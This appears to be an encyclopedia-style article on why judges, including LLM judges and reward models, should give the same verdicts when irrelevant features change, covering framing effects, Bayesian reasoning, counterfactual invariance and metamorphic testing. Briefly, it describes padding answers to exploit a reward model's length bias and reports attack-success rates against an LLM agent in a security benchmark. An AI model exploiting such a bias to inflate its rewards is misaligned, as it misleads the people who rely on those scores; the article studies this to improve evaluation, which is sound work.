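# Invariance of judgements to irrelevant features of what is judged

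## What a judgement process is and why its verdicts should ignore some features

A judgement is invariant if the verdict stays the same when only irrelevant features of the thing being judged change. Suppose someone asks a language model which of two answers to a question, A or B, is better. The model picks A when A is listed first and B when B is listed first. Only the order changed, so the order determined the verdict. Either one of the verdicts is wrong, or the answers are equally good and the model had no basis for preferring one.

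Position bias is the tendency to favour whichever item is in a particular place in a list. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) include order with length, formatting and inserted details about the author as features that change language models' verdicts but carry no information about quality. Human judges have similar biases, and psychologists measured some of them decades before anyone used language models as judges.

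### Judges, items, criteria and verdicts

A judgement process takes in an item and a criterion and returns a verdict. The item is the thing being judged, such as an essay, a grant proposal, a defendant's case or a pair of chatbot answers. The criterion is the standard, such as "does the evidence support this claim?" or "which answer would help the user more?". The verdict can be a choice, a label or a score. The judge, which returns the verdict, can be a person, a panel, an LLM judge or a reward model. An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to grade, compare or classify outputs. A reward model has learned from people's preferences to give numerical scores, which developers usually use to train another model.

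Judging comes in a few common forms. One is scoring a single item, as when an examiner gives an essay 14 out of 20 or a reward model assigns a number to an answer. Another is classifying, as when a referee accepts or rejects a paper or an LLM judge labels messages harmful or harmless. A third is comparing two items, as in the opening case.

The form of a judgement determines which irrelevant features can affect it. A reward model that scores each answer separately can't be affected by the order of the answers, though padding an answer might change its score. In a comparison, the judge receives both answers together, so one has to come first, and the order can affect the verdict.

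### The definition, and why practice settles for less

Chen and colleagues write the judge as a function J, which takes an item x and a criterion c and returns a verdict J(x, c). An edit T turns the item x into a new version, Tx. Some edits leave the correct verdict as it was, and the judge is invariant if none of those edits moves the verdict it actually gives:

$$J(x, c) = J(Tx, c) \quad \text{for every edit } T \text{ that preserves the correct verdict.}$$

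The condition depends on whether an edit changes the correct verdict, not on how large the edit is. If the criterion is whether a claim goes further than its evidence, changing "some" to "all" can change the correct verdict, while rewriting the whole paragraph may not.

In the opening case, the item is the ordered pair (A, B) and the edit turns it into (B, A). The verdict has to name the answer chosen rather than its position. A judge that replies "the first one" both times has picked A and then B, so its verdict has changed. A tester who compares the raw replies would count that as consistent, and would count "the first one" followed by "the second one" as a change, even though the judge picked A both times.

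J can satisfy the definition without being right. A judge that returns the same verdict whatever it reads satisfies the equation, and Chen and colleagues compare such a judge to a thermometer stuck at one reading. We therefore also want a judge to be responsive, meaning that its verdict changes when something relevant changes.

Taken literally, the definition also allows no exceptions, so a judge that reverses one verdict in ten thousand fails it. Hardly any judge that reads what it is given could meet that standard. People and language models sometimes return different verdicts on identical input, so some reversals happen with no edit at all. Reversals are more likely on borderline items. If the pass mark is 50 and an examiner's marks vary by a point or two, an essay worth 70 will always pass, but an essay worth 50 will pass on some days and fail on others. Any text also has endless verdict-preserving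 edits, so nobody could check them all.

In practice, then, the aim is low sensitivity, meaning that verdicts depend little on irrelevant features. Chen and colleagues measure invariance as the probability that the verdict on a randomly drawn item stays the same after an edit drawn at random from a stated family of edits that should not change the verdict. A value of 0.95 means that one edit in twenty changed the verdict. The value depends on the judge, the items and the family of edits, so a judge that scores 0.95 against changes of layout may do much worse against changes of order.

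### The requirement in decision theory

The formal requirement comes from the theory of rational choice. Expected utility theory tells a person to weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman identified four substantive assumptions behind the theory and ranked them by how hard each is to reject. Many theorists had given up the weakest, which lets a chooser ignore any state of the world in which all options have the same outcome. Nobody had given up invariance, the principle that different representations of the same choice problem should lead to the same preference.

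Theorists rarely stated invariance as an assumption, because modelling options as probability distributions over outcomes already implies that two descriptions of the same distribution are the same option. For Tversky and Kahneman, two descriptions are equivalent if the chooser would agree, on reflection, that they describe the same problem. The choice should then be the same under both descriptions, even if the person has not stopped to reflect.

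People break the principle easily. The best-known demonstration is the disease problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students in a classroom chose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another group read them described as lives lost.

| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Respondents |
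|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose it | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is: 28% | 152 |
| Lives lost | 400 people will die: 22% chose it | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die: 78% | 155 |

If 200 of 600 people are saved, 400 die, so on the intended reading the two rows describe the same pair of programmes. Yet the majority preference reversed. Each student saw only one wording, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students (72 minus 22 points) would have chosen differently given the other wording. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

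Their explanation is that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further unit of gain or loss counts for less than the one before. If the reference point is everyone dying, the first 200 lives saved count for more than the next 200, so saving 200 people for certain looks better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600. If the reference point is everyone living, going from 400 deaths to 600 seems a smaller loss than going from none to 200, so the gamble becomes attractive.

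The effect has since been replicated, at a somewhat smaller size. *Online panels in social science research* reports a replication in several samples. Among workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, 73.7% chose the sure option in the "saved" wording and 41.0% in the "die" wording.

Preferring certainty is not a mistake, and neither is preferring the gamble, but in another problem from 1981 most people chose a combination that was worse than one they could have had. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The most common pair, chosen by 73%, was the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, chosen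 by only 3%, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When another 86 people saw the sums already added up, all of them chose the better pair.

The 1986 paper describes one remedy, which is to convert every description into a single standard form before evaluating it, so that differences between descriptions cannot affect the verdict. Human vision does something similar automatically. For example, a white plate still looks round and white from a sharp angle in dim light. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that people do not do this spontaneously with choices.

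Ignoring irrelevant features matters more in judgement than in choice. If a correct verdict exists, a judge that gives different verdicts on equivalent inputs has got at least one of them wrong. A chooser with unstable preferences is incoherent, but there may be no fact about which preference was right.

### Information in the wording

All of this assumes that the two descriptions really are equivalent, and critics have attacked that assumption from two sides.

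One objection is that the descriptions are incomplete. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader may take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. "400 people will die" can likewise suggest at least 400 deaths. On those readings, the sure option is better in the first wording than in the second, and switching is sensible. Most earlier experiments found that the effect disappeared when both halves of each outcome were stated. But DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated the test with 1,697 American adults and four different scenarios, and found that the effect remained. Incomplete descriptions may therefore enlarge the effect, but they do not seem to explain all of it.

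The other complaint goes deeper, because it applies even to complete descriptions. Somebody chose the wording, and the choice can give away what that person knows or thinks. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two descriptions information equivalent when a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's having picked one over the other. Logical equivalence does not guarantee this. The proof takes one step of Bayesian reasoning, which Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, set out in 2008. Let C be some background fact that matters to the decision, and let "A" and "B" be the two wordings. If speakers use "A" more often when C holds than when it does not, then

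$$P(C \mid \text{"A"}) > P(C \mid \text{"B"}).$$

In an invented example, half of all treatments are better than usual. Doctors quote the survival rate for 70% of the better treatments and 40% of the rest, and otherwise quote the mortality rate. A patient who hears a survival rate should put the chance that the treatment is better than usual at 0.35/(0.35 + 0.20), or about 64%. A patient who hears a mortality rate should put it at 0.15/(0.15 + 0.30), or about 33%. The two patients should believe different things about the treatment even though the figures they heard are logically equivalent.

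Speakers do behave in roughly this way. In one of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, people rolled a die six times and described the outcome, and they tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they expected. When three of the six rolls came up black, 83% described the result by the number of black rolls if the die had only one black face, compared with 36% if it had five.

Listeners pick this up, and the inference alone can produce a framing effect. In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) asked students to rate a basketball player from 0 to 10. His average rating was 4.93 when he had "made 40%" of his shots and 3.42 when he had "missed 60%". Other students read one of the two wordings and only guessed how a typical player shoots. Their guesses averaged 42% of shots made after the first wording and 49% after the second.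 The experimenters then gave each guess to a new student, who read the player's record in both wordings. Students given guesses from the "made" group rated him 5.50 on average and the others 4.46, although none of them had seen only one wording. Leong and colleagues note that the scenario called the player's record "quite unusual", which may have enlarged the effect. In a second experiment, people who knew basketball well were less affected by the wording, as one would expect if they had less need to guess.

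It is unclear how far this justifies the answers students gave in 1981. Sher and McKenzie say of such gambles that "we do not know". But they had people describe the disease programmes to an imaginary committee by filling in the numbers in prepared sentences and circling either "be saved" or "die". Of those who preferred the sure option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. So the wording of the sure option reveals something about the speaker's preference.

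The information that wording leaks may not be about the item, though. "Girls are just as good as boys at math" literally asserts equality, but it makes boys the standard. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 1,593 people in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*. They found that readers who were better at detecting such implications were also more likely to adopt them when asked which group has more natural skill. These readers understood the sentence well, but the test scores they had just read about were equal, so what they took from the wording was at best the writer's assumption.

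A change of wording can be relevant to a judge, depending partly on who chose the wording. If a tester picks between two logically equivalent wordings by tossing a coin, the choice gives no information about the item. But a judge that has not been told about the coin toss may still treat the choice as informative, as it could be if an ordinary speaker had made it.

### Four reasons for wanting invariance

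People who ask for invariant verdicts want it for different reasons, and the reasons do not always lead to the same place.

The simplest reason to ignore irrelevant features is that a verdict should be about the item. Someone who reads that an essay got 14 out of 20 takes the number as a fact about the essay. If two of those points came from the typeface, the reader now believes something false about the essay.

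Fairness is a separate concern because it compares how different parties are treated, and like cases should be treated alike. If two hospital committees faced the disease problem with different sheets, patients in the same position would probably get different programmes. This would be unfair even if neither programme were wrong.

Scientists and engineers often care more about reproducibility. A team that repeats an evaluation with a different template and answer order should reach the same result. If it does not, the published ranking of two systems may be due to the template rather than to a difference between the systems.

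Finally, nobody should be able to get a more favourable verdict by choosing how a case is presented. Sher and McKenzie told some participants to persuade a listener to choose the sure option in the disease problem, and these participants picked the "saved" wording more often than those who had to argue for the gamble. They could tell which wording would help their side, and a judge that responds to wording gives everyone with a stake in the verdict a reason to choose the wording that favours them.

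A judge that rejects every application without reading it meets three of the demands: it treats like cases alike, its verdicts are perfectly reproducible, and it doesn't reward polished presentation. It fails only the demand that the verdict be about the item.

A judge may also favour whichever entry comes first. If the organisers of a contest list entries alphabetically by author, anyone who follows the rule will reproduce the results, but Adams will keep beating an equally good Young. If they toss a coin for the order instead, Adams and Young have equal chances and neither can arrange to come first, but a second toss may produce a different winner. Under both arrangements, when two entries are close, their order decides the winner rather than their quality.

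The sharpest conflict comes from information leakage. In the earlier example, doctors tend to quote survival rates for the better treatments. A judge that uses this wording as a hint will be right more often than one that ignores it, so anyone who cares only about accurate verdicts should want the wording to count. But the hint is useful only while speakers have no reason to fake it. Manufacturers who learn that survival figures win approval will all quote them, so the hint becomes worthless and any manufacturer who hasn't learned this loses out for no good reason. Similarly, a teacher reading a pupil's draft in order to help can fairly treat an odd choice of words as a clue to what the pupil has understood, but has good reason to disregard it when marking a competitive examination whose candidates have all been coached.

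## How to decide whether a feature is irrelevant

People use "irrelevant" in three senses, and an argument that settles whether a feature is irrelevant in one sense may have no bearing on another. The word can't simply mean "uninformative", because an examiner who rightly disregards a pupil's odd choice of words is still ignoring real information.

### Three senses of irrelevance

A feature is irrelevant by construction if the question itself rules out its affecting the answer. The question "Which of these two answers is better?" is about a set of answers, and a set has no order, so we know without data that swapping A and B leaves the right answer unchanged. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) takes from the philosopher van Fraassen the general principle that choosing which features bear on a problem also determines which changes leave the problem essentially the same, and that the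 solution may depend only on the chosen features. For example, a physicist predicting how a body falls needs little more than its initial position and velocity, so turning off the lights should not change the prediction.

A feature is evidentially irrelevant if it adds nothing to what the rest of the input reveals about the right answer. Let Y be the correct verdict, Z the feature and X everything else in the input. Then

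$$P(Y \mid X, Z) = P(Y \mid X).$$

A feature can be informative on its own and still satisfy this equation. For example, knowing that the author of a proof is careful gives someone who has only skimmed it more reason to think it is correct, but adds nothing for someone who has checked every step.

Conditional mutual information is one measure of how far the equation fails. It is the average amount by which learning Z reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows X, and it is zero exactly when the equation holds. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, use the same quantity to describe what brain activity represents, and one of their examples also applies to judges. In a variety of apple that turns red as it ripens, a brain response to colour looks like a response to ripeness. To tell the two apart, an experimenter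 needs a variety that can be ripe while still green. How well colour indicates ripeness varies between orchards, so evidential irrelevance is always relative to a population of items.

A feature can be defined as irrelevant and still be evidence of quality. If an assistant always lists her favourite answer first, the order reveals her opinion, and a judge who is unsure which answer is better would benefit from using the order.

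Finally, a feature is irrelevant by rule if it is informative but the judge may not use it. A court may exclude a true confession because the police obtained it unlawfully. An employer may not use an applicant's race or sex, even if it is statistically predictive. Showing that such a feature predicts the right answer doesn't refute the rule, because the rule doesn't depend on the feature being uninformative.

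### Relevance depends on the criterion

Rewriting a casual sentence formally changes the correct verdict if the criterion is tone, but not if the criterion is whether a claim fits its evidence. Chen and colleagues use this example to explain why nobody can sort edits into harmless and harmful ones by looking at the text alone. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies this point to training reward models. It pairs two answers with a question that neither of them addresses and labels the result a tie. Whatever made one answer better for its own question no longer counts, so a reward model that has learned to favor bullet points gets an example in which they don't affect the label.

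Forensic examiners need to make these distinctions within a single case. In the United States, the National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information* gives a formal test of whether information is relevant to an examiner's task. Let P be the proposition that a suspect left a fingerprint, NP the proposition that someone else did, and E the visible features of the prints. Information is relevant if it could help the examiner estimate p(E | P) or p(E | NP).

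By this test, the surface that carried the print is relevant, because a curved surface distorts a print. A confession is irrelevant. The Commission accepts that a confession may well support the inference that the print is the suspect's, but drawing that inference takes no skill in comparing fingerprints and is a matter for police and jurors. Whether a feature is relevant can also change from one step to the next. The suspect's profile is irrelevant while a DNA analyst is working out which genotypes are present in a sample from the crime scene, but the analyst needs it afterwards to decide whether the suspect could have contributed to the sample.

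People who agree on a criterion can still disagree about what is relevant to it. *What do forensic analysts consider relevant to their decision making?* (Gardner, Kelley and colleagues, 2019) found no consensus among analysts. Annotators can also disagree about whether an edit has preserved a text's meaning.

### How much a reputation should count

Reputation is the standard example of a feature that is informative but suspect. Suppose that 50% of the papers from one research group are sound and 20% of those from another. An editor knows these rates and also has a referee's report on each paper. The likelihood ratio of a report is the probability of getting such a report on a sound paper, divided by the probability of getting it on an unsound one. By Bayes' rule,

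$$\text{odds after the report} = \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{odds before it}.$$

Papers from the stronger group start at odds of 1 to 1, and papers from the weaker group at 1 to 4. A report with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises these odds to 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, or probabilities of 80% and 50%. A likelihood ratio of 40 raises them to 40 to 1 and 10 to 1, or about 98% and 91%.

| Likelihood ratio of the report | Stronger group | Weaker group | Gap in percentage points |
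|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uninformative) | 50% | 20% | 30 |
| 4 | 80% | 50% | 30 |
| 40 | 97.6% | 90.9% | 6.7 |
| 400 | 99.8% | 99.0% | 0.7 |

Reputation matters less as the direct evidence grows beyond a ratio of 2, where the gap is widest. The gap never fully closes, so on these assumptions the group's name is irrelevant as evidence only if the report settles the question.

If the editor publishes papers that are at least 75% likely to be sound, a paper from the stronger group needs a report with a ratio of at least 3, and one from the weaker group needs a ratio of at least 12. The name therefore changes the decision only when the report's ratio is between 3 and 12.

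This calculation assumes that a given report is equally good evidence for both groups, and that the referee hasn't already taken the group into account.

### Good's theorem

An ideal reasoner never does better by ignoring the group's name. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967 in a three-page note, which Torsell (2024) reconstructs in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A gambler can work out the probability that a horse will win given only that the champion jockey is riding it, or given everything known about the race. If each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, it isn't obvious why the gambler should prefer the second.

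Good showed that decisions made on more evidence have at least as high an expected utility. Let the agent choose among acts, where act j has utility $u_{ij}$ if hypothesis $H_i$ is true, and let $E_k$ be the possible results of an observation that costs nothing. An agent who decides without looking has to choose one act for every case, and expects

$$\max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i, E_k)\, u_{ij}.$$

An agent who looks can choose a different act for each result, and expects

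$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i, E_k)\, u_{ij}.$$

The two expressions contain the same terms and differ only in where the maximum is taken. A sum of maxima can't be smaller than the maximum of the sums, so looking is at least as good as not looking. The two are equal only if one act is best whatever the observation is.

Ahmed and Salow use a tax analogy in *Don't Look Now*. A government that wants to maximise its citizens' total net income could impose one tax regime on all fifty American states, or choose the best regime for each state separately. Choosing separately can't produce a lower total, because the government could always choose the same regime for every state.

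In the editor's case, suppose that publishing a sound paper is worth 1, publishing an unsound one is worth −3, and rejecting a paper is worth 0. These values give the 75% threshold. If the groups submit equally many papers, 68% of all papers with a ratio of 4 are sound, so an editor who doesn't know which group each paper comes from rejects them all and gains nothing. An editor who does know publishes those from the stronger group and gains an average of 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 per paper.

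The theorem applies to evidence the judge already has, such as the name at the top of a paper, as well as to new evidence. Good argued that consulting evidence one already has is itself an observation, so the same proof applies if doing so takes no time, money or effort.

The benefit is only in expectation, since any particular piece of evidence may mislead. The proof also assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule and that looking doesn't affect the events on which the outcome depends. Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even for someone who updates faultlessly. Their example is an unmarked clock with one hand and sixty possible positions, which a person can read only to within one position either way. The person can pay 60 cents for a bet on "odd" or on "even", and a winning bet pays $1. If the hand is at 53, a person who looks can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and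 two of those are even. Whatever the true position, looking makes the wrong answer seem more likely, so a person who looks always buys the losing bet.

The clock example depends on the disputed assumption that people can receive evidence without knowing exactly what evidence they have received. Someone who knew that the glance had left exactly 52, 53 and 54 open could work out that the hand was at 53. So the example limits the theorem only in an unusual case, and most reasons for ignoring a name do not depend on it.

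### When ignoring an informative feature is still right

Real judges don't process information as the theorem requires, so free information can do harm. Ahmed and Salow cite Geanakoplos (1989), who traced failures of the theorem to faults such as forgetfulness, wishful thinking and taking signals at face value.

The simplest fault is giving a feature the wrong weight. Suppose the editor believes that only 5% of the weaker group's papers are sound, when the true figure is 20%. Given a report with a ratio of 40, the editor puts the probability that the paper is sound at 68%, instead of the correct 91%, and rejects it. An editor who couldn't see the names would have put it at 96% and published the paper. Hiding the names therefore leads to worse decisions on papers with a ratio of 4 and better decisions on papers with a ratio of 40. Which effect is larger depends on how badly people misjudge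 reputations, and experiments with named authors provide evidence about that.

Double counting can happen even if everyone has the rates right. If the referee also knows that the paper comes from the weaker group and marks it down for that, a report that should have had a ratio of 4 comes out neutral. The editor treats the report as independent evidence, applies the group's reputation again, and arrives at 20% instead of 50%. A fingerprint examiner who knows about a confession creates the same problem for a jury that will also hear about the confession.

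A third reason is that verdicts can entrench the rates they are based on. Suppose that 80% of sound papers and 20% of unsound ones get a favourable report, which again is a ratio of 4. If each group submits 100 papers, the stronger group gets 50 favourable reports, 40 of them on sound papers, and the editor publishes all 50 papers. The weaker group gets 32 favourable reports, 16 of them on sound papers, and the editor rejects all its papers because 50% is below the threshold. If the editor then estimates each group's rate by counting the sound papers the journal has published, the rates become 40% and zero. The gap has grown from 30 points to 40 although neither group has changed, and at an estimated rate of zero no report, however good, could get a paper published. Good's theorem concerns one decision at a time, but here each year's verdicts become evidence for the next year's decisions.

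An interested party can choose some features, as in the earlier case of manufacturers who learn to quote survival rates. For language models, the usual example is length. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates how a reward model comes to reward length. In the simulation, a hidden variable, user engagement, affects both the quality of an answer and its length. The reward model receives the length and a noisy measure of quality, and it learns to give length some weight w. This is reasonable for prediction from that data, since length carries information about quality that the noisy measure misses. But anyone who then adds ΔL units of padding raises the reward by w × ΔL without improving the answer.

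Observing an answer's length is different from setting it. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, explain this difference with a small numerical model that applies directly to answer quality and length. Suppose quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and length equals quality plus independent normal noise, also with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone who observes an answer of length a should expect its quality to be a/2, but someone who pads or cuts an answer to length a should still expect its quality to be 0.

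### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, base a definition of invariance on what happens when someone sets a feature. In their notation, X is the whole input, including any part that the unwanted feature has shaped. Z is information that should not influence the verdict but may have influenced X. They write X(z) for the input that would have existed if Z had been z and everything else had been left alone. A judge f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

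$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z, z',$$

ignoring cases that have probability zero.

Counterfactual invariance can require much more than giving the same judgement after a small edit. Suppose the item is a review of some shoes, the criterion is whether shoppers will find the review helpful, and Z is the reviewer's sentiment. A tester might change "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" and leave the rest alone, but a reviewer who had disliked the shoes would have written a different review. Veitch and colleagues observe that very enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which are more helpful for that reason. A counterfactually invariant judge has to disregard any detail that is there because of the enthusiasm, even if that detail would help shoppers.

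Veitch and colleagues leave the choice of irrelevant features, Z, to whoever is using the judge, and that choice can make the requirement trivial or impossible to meet. Fawkes and Evans proved in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) that if all the variables are discrete, then in almost all causal models a judge is counterfactually invariant to Z only if it uses no part of the input that Z affects. If Z affects every part, only a judge that always returns the same verdict qualifies. A judge of essays only has to ignore the name at the top to be invariant to it. But an author's upbringing may have shaped every sentence, so invariance to upbringing could rule out every judge that reads the essay.

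### What correlations can reveal

Nobody can observe the review that an enthusiastic customer would have written if disappointed. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out what statistical pattern an invariant judge would produce in ordinary data, and found that it depends on whether the label caused the text or the text caused the label. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), which applies counterfactual invariance to reward models, notes the same difficulty with length, since the 50-word counterpart of a 100-word response is hard to construct.

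In film reviews, the label comes first, because the reviewer has a star rating in mind and writes the text to explain it. Suppose fans of romantic comedies are generous, so 70% of the romantic comedies in a collection have good ratings, compared with 40% of the horror films. A judge guesses each rating from the text, and in both genres it gets 90% of the good ratings and 90% of the bad ones right. It will guess "good" for 66% of the romantic comedies and 42% of the horror films. Its verdicts are correlated with genre, but it may not be using genre, since the ratings themselves differ by genre. Counterfactual invariance implies only that its verdicts are unrelated to genre among films with the same rating, and this judge meets that condition.

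Readers vote on whether a review is helpful after it is written. Suppose book reviewers are more upbeat than clothing reviewers, and book buyers are also more likely to click "helpful". Sentiment and votes will then be correlated because both depend on the type of product. An invariant judge uses only the parts of the text that sentiment doesn't affect. In Veitch and colleagues' model, those parts are statistically independent of sentiment, so the judge's verdicts should be uncorrelated with sentiment across all reviews.

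Comparing reviews with the same number of votes would be a mistake here. Voters are less generous to clothing reviews than to book reviews, so a clothing review with many votes is probably better written than a book review with the same number. Clothing reviews also tend to be gloomier, so among heavily upvoted reviews, good writing goes with a gloomier tone. A judge that responds only to good writing would therefore look biased against cheerful reviewers.

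| How the data came about | What counterfactual invariance implies | Name of this condition in research on fairness |
|---|---|---|
| The label shaped the text | Verdict independent of the feature among items with the same label | Equalised odds |
| The text shaped the label, and a common cause links label and feature | Verdict independent of the feature across all items | Demographic parity |
| The text shaped the label, and label and feature are linked only by which items got into the data | Verdict independent of the feature among items with the same label | Equalised odds |

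The last row also requires that the parts of the text affected by the feature give no further help in predicting the label. Two of these conditions are well-known definitions of fairness that usually conflict. On this analysis, which of the two an invariant judge should satisfy depends on how the data came about.

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory with BERT, a language model from 2018, by penalising it during training whenever its predictions broke one of the conditions. In one test they marked the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews so that the marks carried information about an irrelevant variable. These reviews are treated as text shaped by its label, the star rating. When they switched the marks, the model's prediction changed for 1.4% of reviews if the penalty matched the causal structure, and for at least 2.8% if it didn't. In another test, on unmarked reviews whose text reflected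 the product category, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives. The penalty also discards more information than it should if parts of the text that the feature doesn't affect are correlated with it through a common cause.

A judge that satisfies the right independence condition may still fail to meet the definition of invariance. In a worst-case example adapted from a two-variable model by Fawkes and Evans, a judge passes half of all essays only if they have a woman's name on them and the other half only if they have a man's name, and the names are assigned at random. Half of the essays under each kind of name pass, so verdict and name are uncorrelated, yet changing the name would reverse every verdict. Fawkes and Evans proved that no set of independence conditions guarantees that even a small share of verdicts would stay the same.

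*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) presents a reward model whose average score on mathematical answers hardly varied with length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across groups of answers sorted by length. This does not prove that the model is invariant to length, because a model that rewards padding in some answers and penalises it equally in others could produce the same result. To tell the two apart, a tester has to change the length of individual answers and score them again.

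## How to test a judge for sensitivity to irrelevant features

A tester can change only an irrelevant feature of an item and have it judged again. If the two verdicts differ, they can't both be correct, so the tester doesn't need to know the right verdict to detect the problem.

### Origins in software testing

Software testers use the same method on programs whose output is hard to check. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. So the tester swaps the endpoints and runs the program again, and if the distances differ, the program contains an error. The routes themselves may differ, because there can be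 several shortest ones, so the tester has to specify which part of the output should stay the same.

*Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general procedure. Testers find a relation that correct outputs must obey, run the program on some starting inputs, use the relation to build follow-up inputs, and run the program on those. If the outputs break the relation, there is a fault somewhere.

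Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied the idea to language software with a testing tool called CheckList. Its invariance tests make edits that should not change a model's prediction, and other tests make edits that should move the prediction in a known direction. Neither kind needs labelled data. In one invariance test, they changed the place names in tweets to airlines, which should not affect whether a tweet is classified as positive or negative. Google's commercial classifier changed its prediction in 20.8% of cases and Microsoft's in 7.0%. A research model that scored 94.8% on a standard benchmark changed its prediction in 6.4% of cases.

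A language model's failed tests are harder to interpret than the route-finding program's. The program should return the same distance whenever it receives the same input, so any difference points to an error. A language model may change its verdict on identical input, so the tester has to find out how often that happens before attributing a changed verdict to the edit.

### The steps of a test

Suppose a company uses an LLM judge to label its support staff's replies as acceptable or unacceptable, and wants to know whether bold type affects the labels. It has 400 replies, ten from each of 40 conversations.

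Before seeing any results, the company writes down which features should make no difference, and under which criterion. Otherwise it could drop any feature that gave an embarrassing result. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) makes this declaration depend on the claim that the test is meant to support. For example, the order in which an agent's tools are listed is irrelevant to a claim about an agent with a certain set of tools, but relevant to a claim about a product that always lists its tools in one order.

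The tester then makes a second version of each reply that differs only in the bold type. The judge's instructions, the model version and the program that extracts the verdict also have to stay the same, or the comparison won't isolate the effect of the bold type.

People now read each pair and confirm that the correct verdict is the same for both versions. Any mistake at this step counts against the judge. If bold type on the wrong word made eight of the 400 replies misleading, a faultless judge would change eight verdicts and appear to have a flip rate of 2%. The readers shouldn't know what the judge decided, because a changed verdict might persuade them that the meaning changed too. De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, used rules and language models to rewrite 19 science problems, then checked the rewritten versions by hand. They also included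 a version that contrasts the problem with other scenarios, which they concede doesn't strictly preserve meaning and treat as a control.

Next, the judge labels the original replies twice and the bold versions once. Suppose 16 of the 400 labels differ between the two original runs, and 44 differ between the first original run and the bold run. The rerun floor is then 4% and the flip rate after the edit is 11%, so the excess flip rate is 7 percentage points.

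A single rerun gives only a rough estimate of the floor. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) compares results from three runs on identical input with results from six. The estimated floor changed by at most 0.4 points and the pooled excess by at most 0.8, so three runs were enough to estimate an average for those judges.

Some runs return no verdict, and the tester has to count them separately. The security benchmark that Bounite and Iklassov studied had only two outcomes, "the attack succeeded" and "the attack failed". In four of their runs the model's software rejected every request, and the benchmark reported that 0% of attacks had succeeded, a figure that on its own would make the system look perfectly secure.

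Last, the tester puts a confidence interval around the excess. Each reply scores 1 if its label changed only after the edit, −1 if it changed only on the rerun, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the excess. If six replies changed in both comparisons, 38 score 1, ten score −1 and the rest score 0. Treating the replies as independent gives a standard error of 1.7 points and a 95% interval from about 3.7 to 10.3 points.

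But ten replies from one conversation aren't independent evidence, because they concern the same customer and problem, and bold type may affect them all in the same way. If replies within a conversation behaved almost identically, the company would in effect have 40 observations. The interval would be about three times as wide (the square root of ten), running from roughly −3.5 to 17.5 points and including zero. To allow for this, the tester can draw whole conversations at random, with replacement, recompute the excess, and repeat this a few thousand times. The spread of the results gives the interval.

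Treating related cases as independent can decide whether a finding stands. Bounite and Iklassov tested the language model Mistral-Nemo-12B as an agent on roughly 400 attacks drawn from ten scenarios, with its tools listed in two orders. Thirty-three attacks succeeded only under one order and seven only under the other. If every attack counts as independent, an imbalance that large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0002). They then computed one difference for each scenario, reversed the signs of the ten differences in every possible combination, and checked how often the total was at least as large as the real one. On that test, the imbalance could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.41).

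### Variation at temperature zero

A language model produces text by repeatedly choosing the next word or part of a word, and a setting called temperature controls how random each choice is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable option, so many evaluators expect identical input to produce an identical verdict, which would make the rerun floor zero.

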